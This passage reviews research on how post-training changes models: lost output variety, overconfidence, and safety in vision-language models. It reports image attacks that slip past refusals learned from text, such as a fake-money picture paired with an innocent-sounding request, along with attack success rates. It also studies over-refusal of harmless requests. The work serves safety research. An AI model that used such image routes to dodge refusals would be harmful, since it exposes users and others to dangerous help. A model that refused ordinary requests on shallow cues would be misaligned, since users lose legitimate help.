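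Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar loss in a much larger collection of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants. They measured the probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. Instruction-tuned models did worse than their base models by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, reasoning models by 0.14 and vision models by 0.07. These averages are all below 0.2, which researchers usually call a small effect. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

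Narrowing alone doesn't explain this result. If alignment had only narrowed the models' output distributions, their most likely responses would have stayed the same and matched people's choices as often as before. They matched less often, so alignment had also changed which responses were most likely.

### Overconfidence after alignment

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy; for example, answers it gives with 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Narrowing can break this match without changing the model's answers. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and in cases like this A is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores A one unit higher than B and β is 0.5, the formula raises the probability of A to 92%. The model still picks A and is still right 60% of the time, but is now overconfident by 32 percentage points.

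OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but that this calibration was much worse after alignment. Average exam scores were almost identical before and after RLHF, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss of calibration.

Later tests on open models had similar results. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, and that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their aligned versions, 22,267 factual questions. Each base model assigned a probability of at least 95% to between 38 and 104 wrong answers, compared with between 560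 and 2,061 for each aligned model.

Part of that increase comes from the chat format. For Llama-3-8B, the count rose from 18 in the base model to 637 in the aligned model with its usual chat prompt, but only to 108 when the aligned model received the base model's prompt. Huang, Li and colleagues attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the weights, but the format made the larger difference in two of the three models they tested this way. In the main comparison, the aligned models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate, so they lost accuracy as well as calibration on obscure facts.

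Some base models start out poorly calibrated. On mathematics problems, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models were severely overconfident before reinforcement learning, and that the training made this worse.

### Narrowing on purpose

Defenders of alignment can reply that much of the narrowing is intended, since a sum should not get varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the narrowing this explains by comparing the variety among all 16 responses with the variety among the correct ones. If training had only removed mistakes, the correct responses would be as varied as before.

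The share of the lost variety that was a narrowing among correct answers depended on the task. It was less than 10% on HumanEval (a programming test), 38% on a second programming test, about 60% in mathematics and 83% in following checkable instructions.

Tasks with no correct answer involve a trade-off between quality and variety. By one measure, 16 base-model stories on the same prompt amounted to about 6.9 different stories, compared with 2.6 after alignment. But a judge model chose the aligned models' stories more than 97% of the time. The aligned model is therefore better for someone who wants one good story, but it may not be for a teacher who wants 30 different ones. The Think model lost the most variety, almost 80%, on questions about contested values and common misconceptions, though Karouzos and colleagues can't tell which opinions disappeared.

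Variety is also useful in mathematics, because a model can answer a question many times and take a vote. Voting over 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24% but the Think model's by only 0.4%, since its answers were nearly all the same. The Think model was still more accurate on a single attempt than the base model was with voting. On harder problems, variety can matter more. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning often lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, even as it raises the success rate of a single attempt.

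### Getting the variety back

If the variety is still in the model, a user might recover it by raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. In the digit example with β = 0.25, a temperature of 2 reduces the share of "7" among the digits from 86% to 45%.

Raising the temperature also makes unsuitable tokens more likely. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 unsuitable tokens, each with a probability of one in a billion. Together they make up 0.01% of the total at a temperature of 1, but about 61% at a temperature of 2. West and Potts found this problem when they raised the temperature of the smaller aligned models until their output was at least as random as the base model's. The valid numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, and much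 of the added randomness went into invalid answers.

Changes to the prompt have had mixed results. Asking for ten random numbers at once made them more evenly distributed. But base models kept their advantage in bargaining and negotiation under all ten prompt wordings that Shapira and colleagues could test, including an instruction to predict what a human would do. Binz and colleagues gave models details such as a participant's age and nationality, but this hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's responses. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think model answer without reasoning first, its answers became less accurate and no more varied overall.

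Confidence may be easier to recover than variety. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the confidence that aligned models stated in words was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Repeated sampling is less promising. When Huang, Li and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that an aligned model had confidently got wrong, the model kept repeating the same false answer 68% of the time. None of the five remedies they tried without retraining removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

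### Using a base model instead

Switching to a base model avoids the narrowing, but base models are hard to use. Shapira and colleagues got usable predictions from them only by ending each prompt with a half-finished line of code for the model to complete. With looser wording, the total probability that base models gave to the permitted decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. Base models have also had no safety training, and West and Potts say they don't recommend releasing untested ones to the public.

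For some purposes, further training may work better than going back to the base model. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on records of people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicted behaviour in experiments outside its training data better than the original model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model match human behaviour more closely when the training examples show what people did.

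## Safety training across text and images, and its cost to visual ability

Most of the evidence so far comes from text-only models. Adding images can make the trade-off worse, because safety learned from text may not carry over to images, and further safety training may damage visual ability. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured both effects.

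### Safety lost during adaptation

Lee and colleagues started their main experiments with LLaMA-2 Chat, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They turned it into a vision-language model using the recipe behind LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM. They first trained only the small network that connects the image encoder to the language model, then trained that network and the language model together on conversations about images. Before training, they removed every example that automatic filters flagged as unsafe, so that harmful training data could not explain the result.

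The model became much less safe anyway. Its attack success rate on harmful text requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On three tests with images, the rate was 96.2%, but there is no earlier rate for comparison because LLaMA-2 Chat could not take images. Some of the image prompts contain no harmful words. One pairs a picture of a pile of fake money with a request for the steps to create "this product", so there is very little in the text to trigger a refusal from a model that has only learned to refuse harmful text.

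The model kept its other abilities. It averaged 51.4% both before and after adaptation on seven text tests covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and other languages. The conversations about images probably gave it practice in general language skills but almost none in refusing, so safety was the skill it was most likely to forget.

Some of the caution the model lost was excessive. LLaMA-2 Chat refused 68.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest before adaptation and only 19.6% after. When Lee and colleagues adapted Vicuna, another chat model with 7 billion parameters, attack success on text rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, but refusals of harmless prompts hardly changed, going from 27.3% to 25.3%. Adaptation had made Vicuna worse at treating harmful and harmless requests differently, rather than more willing to answer requests of every kind.

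### Adding safety training during or after adaptation

Lee and colleagues tried to repair the damage with SFT on VLGuard, a safety dataset with images. They mixed VLGuard into the adaptation data for one model and trained another on it after adaptation was complete.

They tested DPO on Tulu-2, which has the same architecture as LLaMA-2 but had gone through SFT only, so earlier RLHF could not affect the result. They trained one version on text-only response pairs and the other on pairs about images. The table's visual score is the average accuracy on MMBench, MME and SEED-Bench, three sets of multiple-choice questions about images. All figures are percentages.

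| Version | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless text prompts refused | Visual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat after adaptation | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| Safety SFT mixed into adaptation | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| Safety SFT after adaptation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| Tulu-2 after adaptation | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 65.3 |
| DPO on text pairs | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 63.4 |
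| DPO on image pairs | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 61.3 |

Mixing in the safety data made the model much safer on images with almost no loss of visual ability, but its text safety remained weak. The model was also less safe on SIUO than its image average suggests. In SIUO, a request may be harmful only in combination with its picture, and the model still answered 39.5% of the prompts harmfully.

Safety SFT after adaptation nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the average visual score fell by 22 points, mostly because accuracy on MME dropped from 61.2% to 2.0%. MMBench fell from 65.3% to 60.1% and SEED-Bench from 67.1% to 64.3%, so the average loss without MME would have been four points. MME questions have two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50%. The much lower score suggests that the model had stopped answering in the required form.

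The model's refusals of harmless text prompts rose to 73.2%, slightly above LLaMA-2 Chat's rate before adaptation. The same procedure raised Vicuna's refusals to 92.8%, more than three times the original rate.

DPO on text pairs is the clearest case of safety gains on text failing to carry over to images. It lowered attack success by 24 points on text but by less than five on images. It reduced visual ability only slightly. The reported average visual score of 63.4% looks too low, since the three scores behind it average 64.9%. DPO on image pairs improved safety on both text and images but nearly tripled refusals of harmless prompts. Its loss of visual ability again came mainly from MME, where the score fell from 63.2% to 50.2%. Both DPO models remained less safe than the model given safety SFT after adaptation, so their better visual scores do not prove that DPO is the better method.

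Training on safety data alone may explain much of the heavy visual loss after SFT. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), which introduced VLGuard, added 5,000 ordinary examples from each model's original training data to safety training done after adaptation. It reports much lower harmfulness with similar or better helpfulness.

### Do the two kinds of training conflict?

To look for the cause, Lee and colleagues gave harmful questions to LLaMA-2 Chat before and after adaptation and compared the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. Earlier research had identified layers 6 to 14 as the most important for recognising and refusing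 harmful requests.

The deepest layers changed most, so these figures do not single out layers 6 to 14. A second, more informative experiment repeated the adaptation while keeping the weights of some layers fixed.

| Layers kept fixed | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Visual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 | 64.3 |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 65.1 |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 65.2 |
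| 15 to 31 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 48.3 |

Only freezing layers 6 to 14 made the model safer without reducing its visual ability. But text attacks still succeeded about four times as often as they did against LLaMA-2 Chat, so most of the safety loss occurred even though the weights of those layers did not change. Changes to earlier layers gave the frozen layers different inputs, and later layers may have used their outputs differently.

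Lee and colleagues also argue that safety training and vision-language adaptation have diverging objectives, which would explain why mixing the two worked poorly. They trained one copy of the adapted model on VLGuard and another on further conversations about images, then gave both copies harmful text questions. The hidden states of the copy trained on conversations stayed close to those of the adapted model. In the safety-trained copy, their similarity to the adapted model's hidden states fell to about 0.7 in the higher layers.

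This is weak evidence of a conflict. The questions were all harmful, and a model that now refuses such questions instead of answering them is bound to have different hidden states. Two kinds of training can change a model in different ways without either raising the other's loss. The mixed training is a more direct test for conflict, and the visual score fell by only 0.2 points in that test.

Another possible explanation for the weak text safety after mixed training is that the model learned to be careful mainly when an image was present, since VLGuard teaches safety with images. When the same data was used after adaptation, no ordinary conversations were mixed in to stop refusals from spreading to text.

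### Merging a safe model with a capable one

The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is to average the weights of those two copies:

θ_merged = 0.4 θ_safe + 0.6 θ_chat

The merged model had attack success rates of 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images. Its visual score was 61.6%, compared with 42.3% for the safety-trained copy and 64.4% for the copy trained on more conversations.

Both copies started from the same adapted model, so one can write each as that model plus a change, θ_safe = θ_adapted + Δ_safe and θ_chat = θ_adapted + Δ_chat. Substituting these gives

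θ_merged = θ_adapted + 0.4 Δ_safe + 0.6 Δ_chat

The merged model thus contains only two-fifths of the change from safety training, yet it was just as safe on these tests. Much of the visual damage was apparently unnecessary. Lin and colleagues found the same for part of the alignment tax when they averaged language models. Averaging the safety-trained copy with the adapted model itself would show whether the extra conversations contributed anything.

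The method did less well with Vicuna. Merging kept attack success at about 1% and cut refusals of harmless prompts from 92.8% to 31.1%, but the visual score was 49.4%, almost 12 points below the adapted model's. Lee and colleagues also chose the 0.4 ratio for LLaMA-2 by comparing ratios on the same tests they report, which slightly favours the merged model.

Multiple-choice tests may miss some of the harm. *MergeHEIR* (2026) reports that merging VLMs with different specialities, such as charts and geometry, can cause hallucination, which it attributes to disruption in how the language model uses visual evidence. Those models were not safety-trained, so merging a safe copy with a capable one may not cause the same problem.

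### Using a refusal signal learned from text

Methods other than training can also make a VLM safer on images. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) argued that adding an image moves a model's hidden states away from the region where the language model learned to be safe. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that models with a larger gap between their image and text representations were less safe. On this account, the model still has a usable safety signal, and correcting the shift in hidden states could restore refusals.

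D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested this on five recent open VLMs without changing their weights. They first computed a refusal direction from text alone. This direction is the average hidden state for harmful prompts that the model refused, minus the average for harmless prompts that it answered. Steering means moving a hidden state along this direction, which makes the model more likely to refuse.

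Steering in proportion to how far a hidden state already pointed towards refusal worked poorly at first. Any image, harmful or not, gave the hidden state a large component in the refusal direction, so the method often pushed the model to refuse harmless pictures too. D'Incà and colleagues estimated that component from images filled with random colours and subtracted it. If h is the hidden state, m the average hidden state for the coloured images and d the refusal direction scaled to length 1, their rule is in effect:

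h_new = h + r d, if (h − m) · d > 0

h_new = h, otherwise

The step r is the distance from h − m to the average refused text prompt or the average answered one, whichever is nearer. This keeps the change within the range the model covers with ordinary text.

Suppose the coloured images score 4.6 along the refusal direction, a harmful photograph scores 5.0 and a harmless one scores 4.4. Both photographs score high, but subtracting 4.6 leaves 0.4 for the harmful one and −0.2 for the harmless one, so the rule steers the model only for the harmful photograph.

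The table shows the percentage of photographs each model refused to describe and its accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images. Each cell gives the values before and after steering.

| Model | Harmful photographs refused | Harmless photographs refused | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
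| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Four of the five models became much more likely to refuse harmful photographs without scoring lower on MMMU. Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its MMMU score, and its score on a harder version of the test fell from 35.6% to 24.5%. It refused harmless photographs only slightly more often, so checking those refusals alone would have missed the problem. A rival method that trains a safety classifier on images lowered Qwen3.5's MMMU score even further, to 30.8%.

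The signal also carried over to video, though its effect varied by model. When harmful videos came with innocent-sounding requests, steering raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL3.5's only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

These results probably overstate the gain in safety. D'Incà and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". On HADES, a set of image attacks, steered InternVL3.5 refused 88.3% of prompts by this count, but a safety classifier judged only 79.8% of its responses safe. At least 8.5% of the responses therefore contained a refusal phrase but were judged unsafe. Refusing to describe a violent photograph also matters less for safety than refusing to explain how to commit the violence.

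### What text and image safety share

Steering a model along a direction computed from text can make it refuse harmful photographs, so models don't handle harmful text and harmful images in entirely separate ways. This worked even on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, which has the same basic design as the models that Lee and colleagues built. That model refused only a third of the harmful text prompts used to compute the direction, but steering raised its refusals of harmful photographs by 28.1 percentage points, from almost zero. A model with high attack success after adaptation may therefore still have an internal signal of harm in images, but one that is too weak, or too mixed with the effect of the image itself, to produce a refusal.

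Experiments that disable parts of a network also point to a shared safety mechanism for text and images. In each of ten VLMs, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, found between 48 and 130 neurons that cause refusals of harmful text. When they held these neurons at their average values for safe requests, refusals of openly harmful requests fell by 43 percentage points on average. When only the image was harmful and the question was neutral, refusals fell by about 20 points, from an average of 65%.

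The sharing is only partial, because the models still refused many harmful images. Li and colleagues found at most nine neurons per model that were specific to harmful images, and disabling them had no consistent effect on new images. They conclude that visual safety is spread across many neurons. A small set of text neurons cannot cover all of it, which may be why the models, even with steering, failed to refuse between a fifth and more than half of the harmful photographs.

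Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, likewise found that the text refusal direction partly overlaps with the average shift that an image causes. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.35, and the similarity was positive at all 15 combinations of model and layer tested. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the average shift raised refusals of 63 image attacks from 15.9% to 61.9%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. But no single correction worked best for every model family. Across all 15 combinations, subtracting the shift raised refusals by an average of 41 points when the researchers counted refusals by matching set phrases, but by only 8 when a language model judged the responses.

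An image can also change refusals without making a model worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to text requests. They described the results with two quantities from signal detection theory:

separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

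Here H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher threshold means fewer refusals.

In a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained without VLGuard's safety data, the blank image lowered H from 61.8% to 29.3% and F from 20.9% to 4.8%. The threshold rose from 0.25 to 1.10, but the separation stayed at about 1.1. The model still distinguished the two sets of requests as well as before, but it was less willing to refuse either. In a version trained with VLGuard data mixed in, the image instead raised H from 87.2% to 95.4%. This fits the idea that safety training with images can teach a model to be more cautious whenever an image is present.

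Together, these findings suggest that safety training for images can build on what a model already represents about harm. Part of the task is to connect those representations to the decision to refuse, which may require much smaller changes than safety SFT made to LLaMA-2 Chat. The findings do not show that steering works better than training or merging, because the studies used different models, tests and definitions of refusal.

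### How far the older results apply

Lee and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter language models from 2023, one adaptation recipe and one safety dataset for SFT. They also found high attack success rates in three other released VLMs, but did not compare these with their underlying language models. Their results show that harmless visual training can remove safety and that a crude repair can reduce visual ability. The losses in safety and visual ability could be quite different in size in a current model.

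Newer models keep more of their text safety when an image is present. Li and colleagues tested ten models and found that five refused over 90% of openly harmful requests whatever image came with them. They concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text. Zhang and colleagues dispute this, because a blank image clearly moved the refusal threshold in 17 of their 22 model settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. The choice of requests explains part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues selected requests that models refuse very reliably in text, so few cases were borderline and an image could raise the refusal rate only slightly.

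Some newer models still rarely refuse when a harmful image is paired with a neutral question. Gemma-4-31B refused 89.1% of such inputs but GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 10.4%, although Li and colleagues class both as natively multimodal rather than as language models with vision added later. A developer starting from Gemma-4-31B needs to add far less safety training, and so has less reason to risk its visual ability.

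## Why safety-tuned vision-language models refuse harmless requests

Safety training with images often makes a vision-language model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In one example from *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a model was shown people playing basketball and asked to judge whether the sentence "Shoot!!" was safe. Its written reasoning mentioned the sporting meaning, but the model refused to answer because the word was ambiguous.

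One cause of refusals of harmless requests is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but doesn't make that answer right. If nearly every training example with a certain word or kind of image ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse whenever that cue appears, without learning to recognise harm.

### How a cue can stand in for harm

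A model with only two features is enough to produce the problem. Suppose it gives each request a score and refuses with probability 1 / (1 + e^−score), where

score = w_harm h + w_cue c + b

Here h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and b is a constant. The cue might be a particular word. Because words are easier to detect than intentions, c is 2 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. In the training data, the cue appears in every harmful request and in no harmless one.

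Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the prediction error times the value of its feature. Since c is twice as large as h, w_cue is always twice w_harm if both weights start at zero. The cue therefore adds four times as much to the score as harm does. If training ends with scores of 4 for harmful requests and −4 for harmless ones, the cue accounts for 6.4 of the 8-point difference and harm for 1.6.

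| Request | Score | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the cue | 4 | 98% |
| Harmless, without the cue | −4 | 2% |
| Harmless, with the cue | 2.4 | 92% |

The model looks almost perfect on harmful requests that contain the cue and harmless requests that don't, which are the only kinds in its training data. It refuses most harmless requests that contain the cue because the cue and the harm always appeared together in training. Relying on the cue also leads it to answer some harmful requests that lack it. Adding harmless requests that contain the cue to the training data would help, because the model's errors on them would reduce w_cue, the weight it gives the cue.

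### VLGuard and the claim of almost no cost

Most experiments on this problem use VLGuard, the safety dataset that Lee and colleagues also used. Its training set has 2,000 images and about 3,000 pairs of instructions and answers. The 1,023 harmless images each come with one harmless and one harmful instruction, while the 977 harmful images each come with a single instruction and an answer explaining why the image is unsafe. About two-thirds of the examples therefore train the model not to do what the user asked.

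*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, which introduced the VLGuard dataset, tests it with and without ordinary training examples. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percentages.

| Training data | Average on visual tests | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 61.4 | 8.8 |
| VLGuard only | 61.6 | 58.4 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples | 62.8 | 19.2 |
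| VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary text-only examples | 61.5 | 18.9 |

Fine-tuning on VLGuard alone raised refusals of harmless prompts more than sixfold, while the average visual score stayed the same. The claim that safety tuning has almost no downside therefore depends on adding ordinary examples, and even then refusals roughly doubled. But the finished model still refused fewer harmless prompts than Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, which had refused 26% of them before it learned to process images.

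### Stock refusals and blank images

In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) found larger losses in some newer models. They tested VLGuard with its original answers and with new answers that gave reasons. The table shows accuracy on MMStar, where each question has one image, and on the multi-image part of MMT-Bench.

| Model and test | Before | VLGuard, original answers | VLGuard, answers with reasons |
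|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, one image | 58.5 | 51.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, several images | 62.9 | 45.8 | 61.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, one image | 62.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, several images | 60.7 | 58.7 | 59.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, one image | 69.8 | 49.1 | 66.5 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, several images | 61.3 | 40.8 | 58.3 |

With the original answers, Qwen2-VL lost 17 points on questions with several images, while InternVL2.5 lost only two. Ding and colleagues found that most of the failed responses began with "I'm sorry". Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from refusals, and the models may have processed the images as well as before.

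For the newer models, Ding and colleagues left out the 5,000 ordinary examples in the original recipe, so the only harmless examples were the 1,000 or so in VLGuard itself. Their results are good reason for caution about training on VLGuard alone, but they don't refute the original claim.

They suspected that the stock refusals in VLGuard had made the models too cautious about images in general. To check this, they took harmless instructions from MSSBench, a test in which the picture determines whether a request is safe, and either replaced each picture with a white image or removed it. The table gives the percentage of instructions that each VLGuard-trained model refused.

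| Harmless instruction shown with | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own harmless picture | 32.6 | 42.5 |
| A white image | 42.2 | 48.7 |
| No image | 17.6 | 38.0 |

Qwen2-VL refused more than twice as often with a white image as without an image, so the presence of an image had itself become a cue to refuse. The evidence is weaker for InternVL2.5, which already refused 38% of the instructions without an image.

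Zhang and colleagues tested how adding a blank image to harmless but risky-sounding requests affects refusals. The image made LLaVA-1.5 refuse less often when its training data did not include VLGuard, but raised refusals from 56.8% to 71.9% when it did. A photograph had a similar effect, while neutral text had little effect on the VLGuard version. VLGuard is not the only possible cause, since a blank image also made some other models stricter.

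### Giving reasons instead of stock refusals

Ding and colleagues used InternVL2.5-78B, a larger relative of one of the models they were training, to write the answers with reasons. They prompted it to explain why each of VLGuard's 2,000 unsafe inputs was unsafe and then to respond safely. They didn't change the answers to harmless inputs.

The new answers seem to have restored 16 points for Qwen2-VL on questions with several images. But the version trained on the original answers came from other researchers, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Ding and colleagues trained both versions of InternVL2.5 themselves with the same settings, and there the new answers recovered a point or less. The large recovery in MiMo-VL, a reasoning model, is better evidence that stock refusals harm performance.

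The new answers mostly made InternVL2.5 less cautious, and only slightly better at judging danger. On MSSBench, the model trained on the original answers responded properly to 60.3% of unsafe cases and 63.3% of safe ones. With reasons, the figures were 35.4% and 88.3%. If every failure on a safe case counts as a refusal, the formulas that Zhang and colleagues used give these results:

| InternVL2.5-8B trained on | Separation | Threshold |
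|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, original answers | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| VLGuard, answers with reasons | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The refusal threshold rose much more than the separation between safe and unsafe cases did. As a result, the model answered more of the safe cases, but it was also considerably less cautious in the unsafe ones.

Ding and colleagues then built their own dataset of 4,000 examples, each with two images. Some of the requests are harmful only because of how the images combine. For example, a camera and a bedroom are each harmless, but together they can imply secret filming. The target answers describe the images, reason about the risk and then respond safely. Training on this dataset plus 500 ordinary examples raised InternVL2.5's average on five general tests from 60.47% to 61.30%.

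That gain came almost entirely from the ordinary examples, since the average was 60.53% without them. When Ding and colleagues replaced the reasoned answers with "I'm sorry" refusals to the same requests, the average was 59.86%, about 1.4 points lower than with the reasoned answers.

They say that their method involves no trade-off with general ability, but it increased over-refusal. MOSSBench contains 300 harmless requests with images, chosen because they tend to provoke refusals. InternVL2.5 refused 5.7% of them before safety training and 20.3% after training on the new dataset, which is still far fewer than the 87.3% it refused after training on VLGuard.

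### Opening words that trigger refusals

Cues can also come from the wording of a request, such as its first word, even when that word doesn't determine whether the request is harmful. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao et al., 2025) reports that among the instructions in VLGuard, "share" opened only unsafe requests, while one common question word opened more than 80% of the safe ones.

Counting words can't prove that a model uses the cue, so they also tested the cue's effect on a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on VLGuard. They replaced "Share" with a blank placeholder in harmless requests that began with that word, then measured the probability of a refusal. The probability fell, which is direct evidence that the word contributed to the refusals.

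They then reworded VLGuard's harmless test requests to begin with "Share". The table shows the percentage that each version of LLaVA-1.5-7B refused.

| Version | Original wording | Reworded to begin with "Share" |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| VLGuard mixed into visual training | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| VLGuard after visual training | 2.7 | 90.8 |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3 | 7.6 |

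The rewording made almost no difference to the original model, so the new requests were not inherently hard to answer. The test is artificial, but over-refusal also appeared without rewording. Mixing in VLGuard raised refusals of the harmless requests in SPA-VL, another safety dataset, from 14.7% to 68.7%.

The last two rows of the table show the remedy that Chen, Yao and colleagues propose, machine unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge instead of teaching the model a refusal. Their better method, RMU, trains the model on harmful requests with the loss

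‖M(x) − c v‖²

where M(x) is the hidden state for request x at a chosen layer, v is a random vector and c sets its size. Lowering this loss replaces the model's representation of the request with something meaningless. A second loss, on harmless examples, preserves ordinary answers. NPO instead treats harmful content as a negative example and trains the model to make it less likely.

Neither method trains the model on a stock refusal, so the model has no such refusal to associate with a word like "Share". But after RMU, it gave irrelevant answers to 94% of VLGuard's harmful requests and refused only 5%. The model could therefore still use the shortcut, giving irrelevant answers to harmless requests that contain "Share", and a refusal rate would not count them. Irrelevant answers may also confuse users more than clear refusals.

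### Safety data from the model itself

Reasoning models can become overly cautious when trained on another model's reasoning. Yousaf and colleagues studied this in LLaVA-CoT, a vision-language reasoning model. They trained one version on Think-in-Safety, a dataset of safety reasoning written by a stronger outside model. They trained a second version on the same requests, but with responses written by LLaVA-CoT itself.

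A simple instruction to refuse reduced attack success from 55.6% to zero when the harmful request was in text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when it was in an image. This was not enough to produce safe examples, so Yousaf and colleagues guided LLaVA-CoT in stages. The model wrote initial reasoning, revised it with guidance about the harm, and then wrote a final answer with separate guidance about the decision. It answered harmless requests without any guidance.

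The table shows averages over two tests of over-refusal, MMSafetyAware and MOSSBench, and two sets of attacks.

| Version of LLaVA-CoT | Harmless requests refused | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 30.7% | 58.1% |
| VLGuard | 93.2% | 0.5% |
| Reasoning from the outside model | 71.7% | 2.8% |
| Its own guided reasoning | 55.9% | 1.7% |

Self-generated data reduced over-refusal by 16 points at a similar level of safety, which fits the view that unfamiliar training data causes avoidable damage. Most of the improvement was on MMSafetyAware, where refusals fell from 82.0% to 57.5%. On MOSSBench, refusals fell only from 61.3% to 54.3%, still far above the original model's 16.3%. In a second model, R1-OneVision, self-generated data reduced average over-refusal from 69.5% to 58.7%, while attack success rose from 1.3% to 2.6%.

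The comparison can't show that familiarity alone made the difference. The outside model's answers may have been more cautious, in which case LLaVA-CoT would have learned that caution however familiar the wording was. The self-generated version also learned from its own unguided answers to harmless requests, which probably made it less likely to refuse them.

### Adding harmless requests that look harmful

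*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, October 2026) tests the remedy that the two-feature example suggests. Visual grounding means answering a request by marking a point or drawing a box on an image. The researchers found that models refused harmful requests much less often when asked to answer this way than when asked to answer in words. They trained two models to refuse in both cases.

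Their training data contained many harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. One kind of harmful example asks the model to pick out "the researcher" in a photograph of strangers, which it could do only by relying on stereotypes. In the harmless version, added text identifies the person who leads a research project. Both versions have the same sort of image and question, so the model can't use either the image or the question as a cue to refuse. The training target for each harmless request was the original model's response, provided it was correct.

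Each training set had 120 to 300 refusals, at least 1,400 harmless examples and about 1,500 ordinary grounding tasks. Refusals made up less than a tenth of the data, compared with about two-thirds of VLGuard.

Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmful questions on one test rose from 78.0% to 92.9%, while its refusals of the harmless requests in MOSSBench rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. The second model, VisionReasoner-7B, started out much less safe. Its refusals rose from 41.0% to 94.8% on harmful questions and from 2.3% to 13.0% on MOSSBench. A large gain in safety can evidently come with a fairly small rise in over-refusal.

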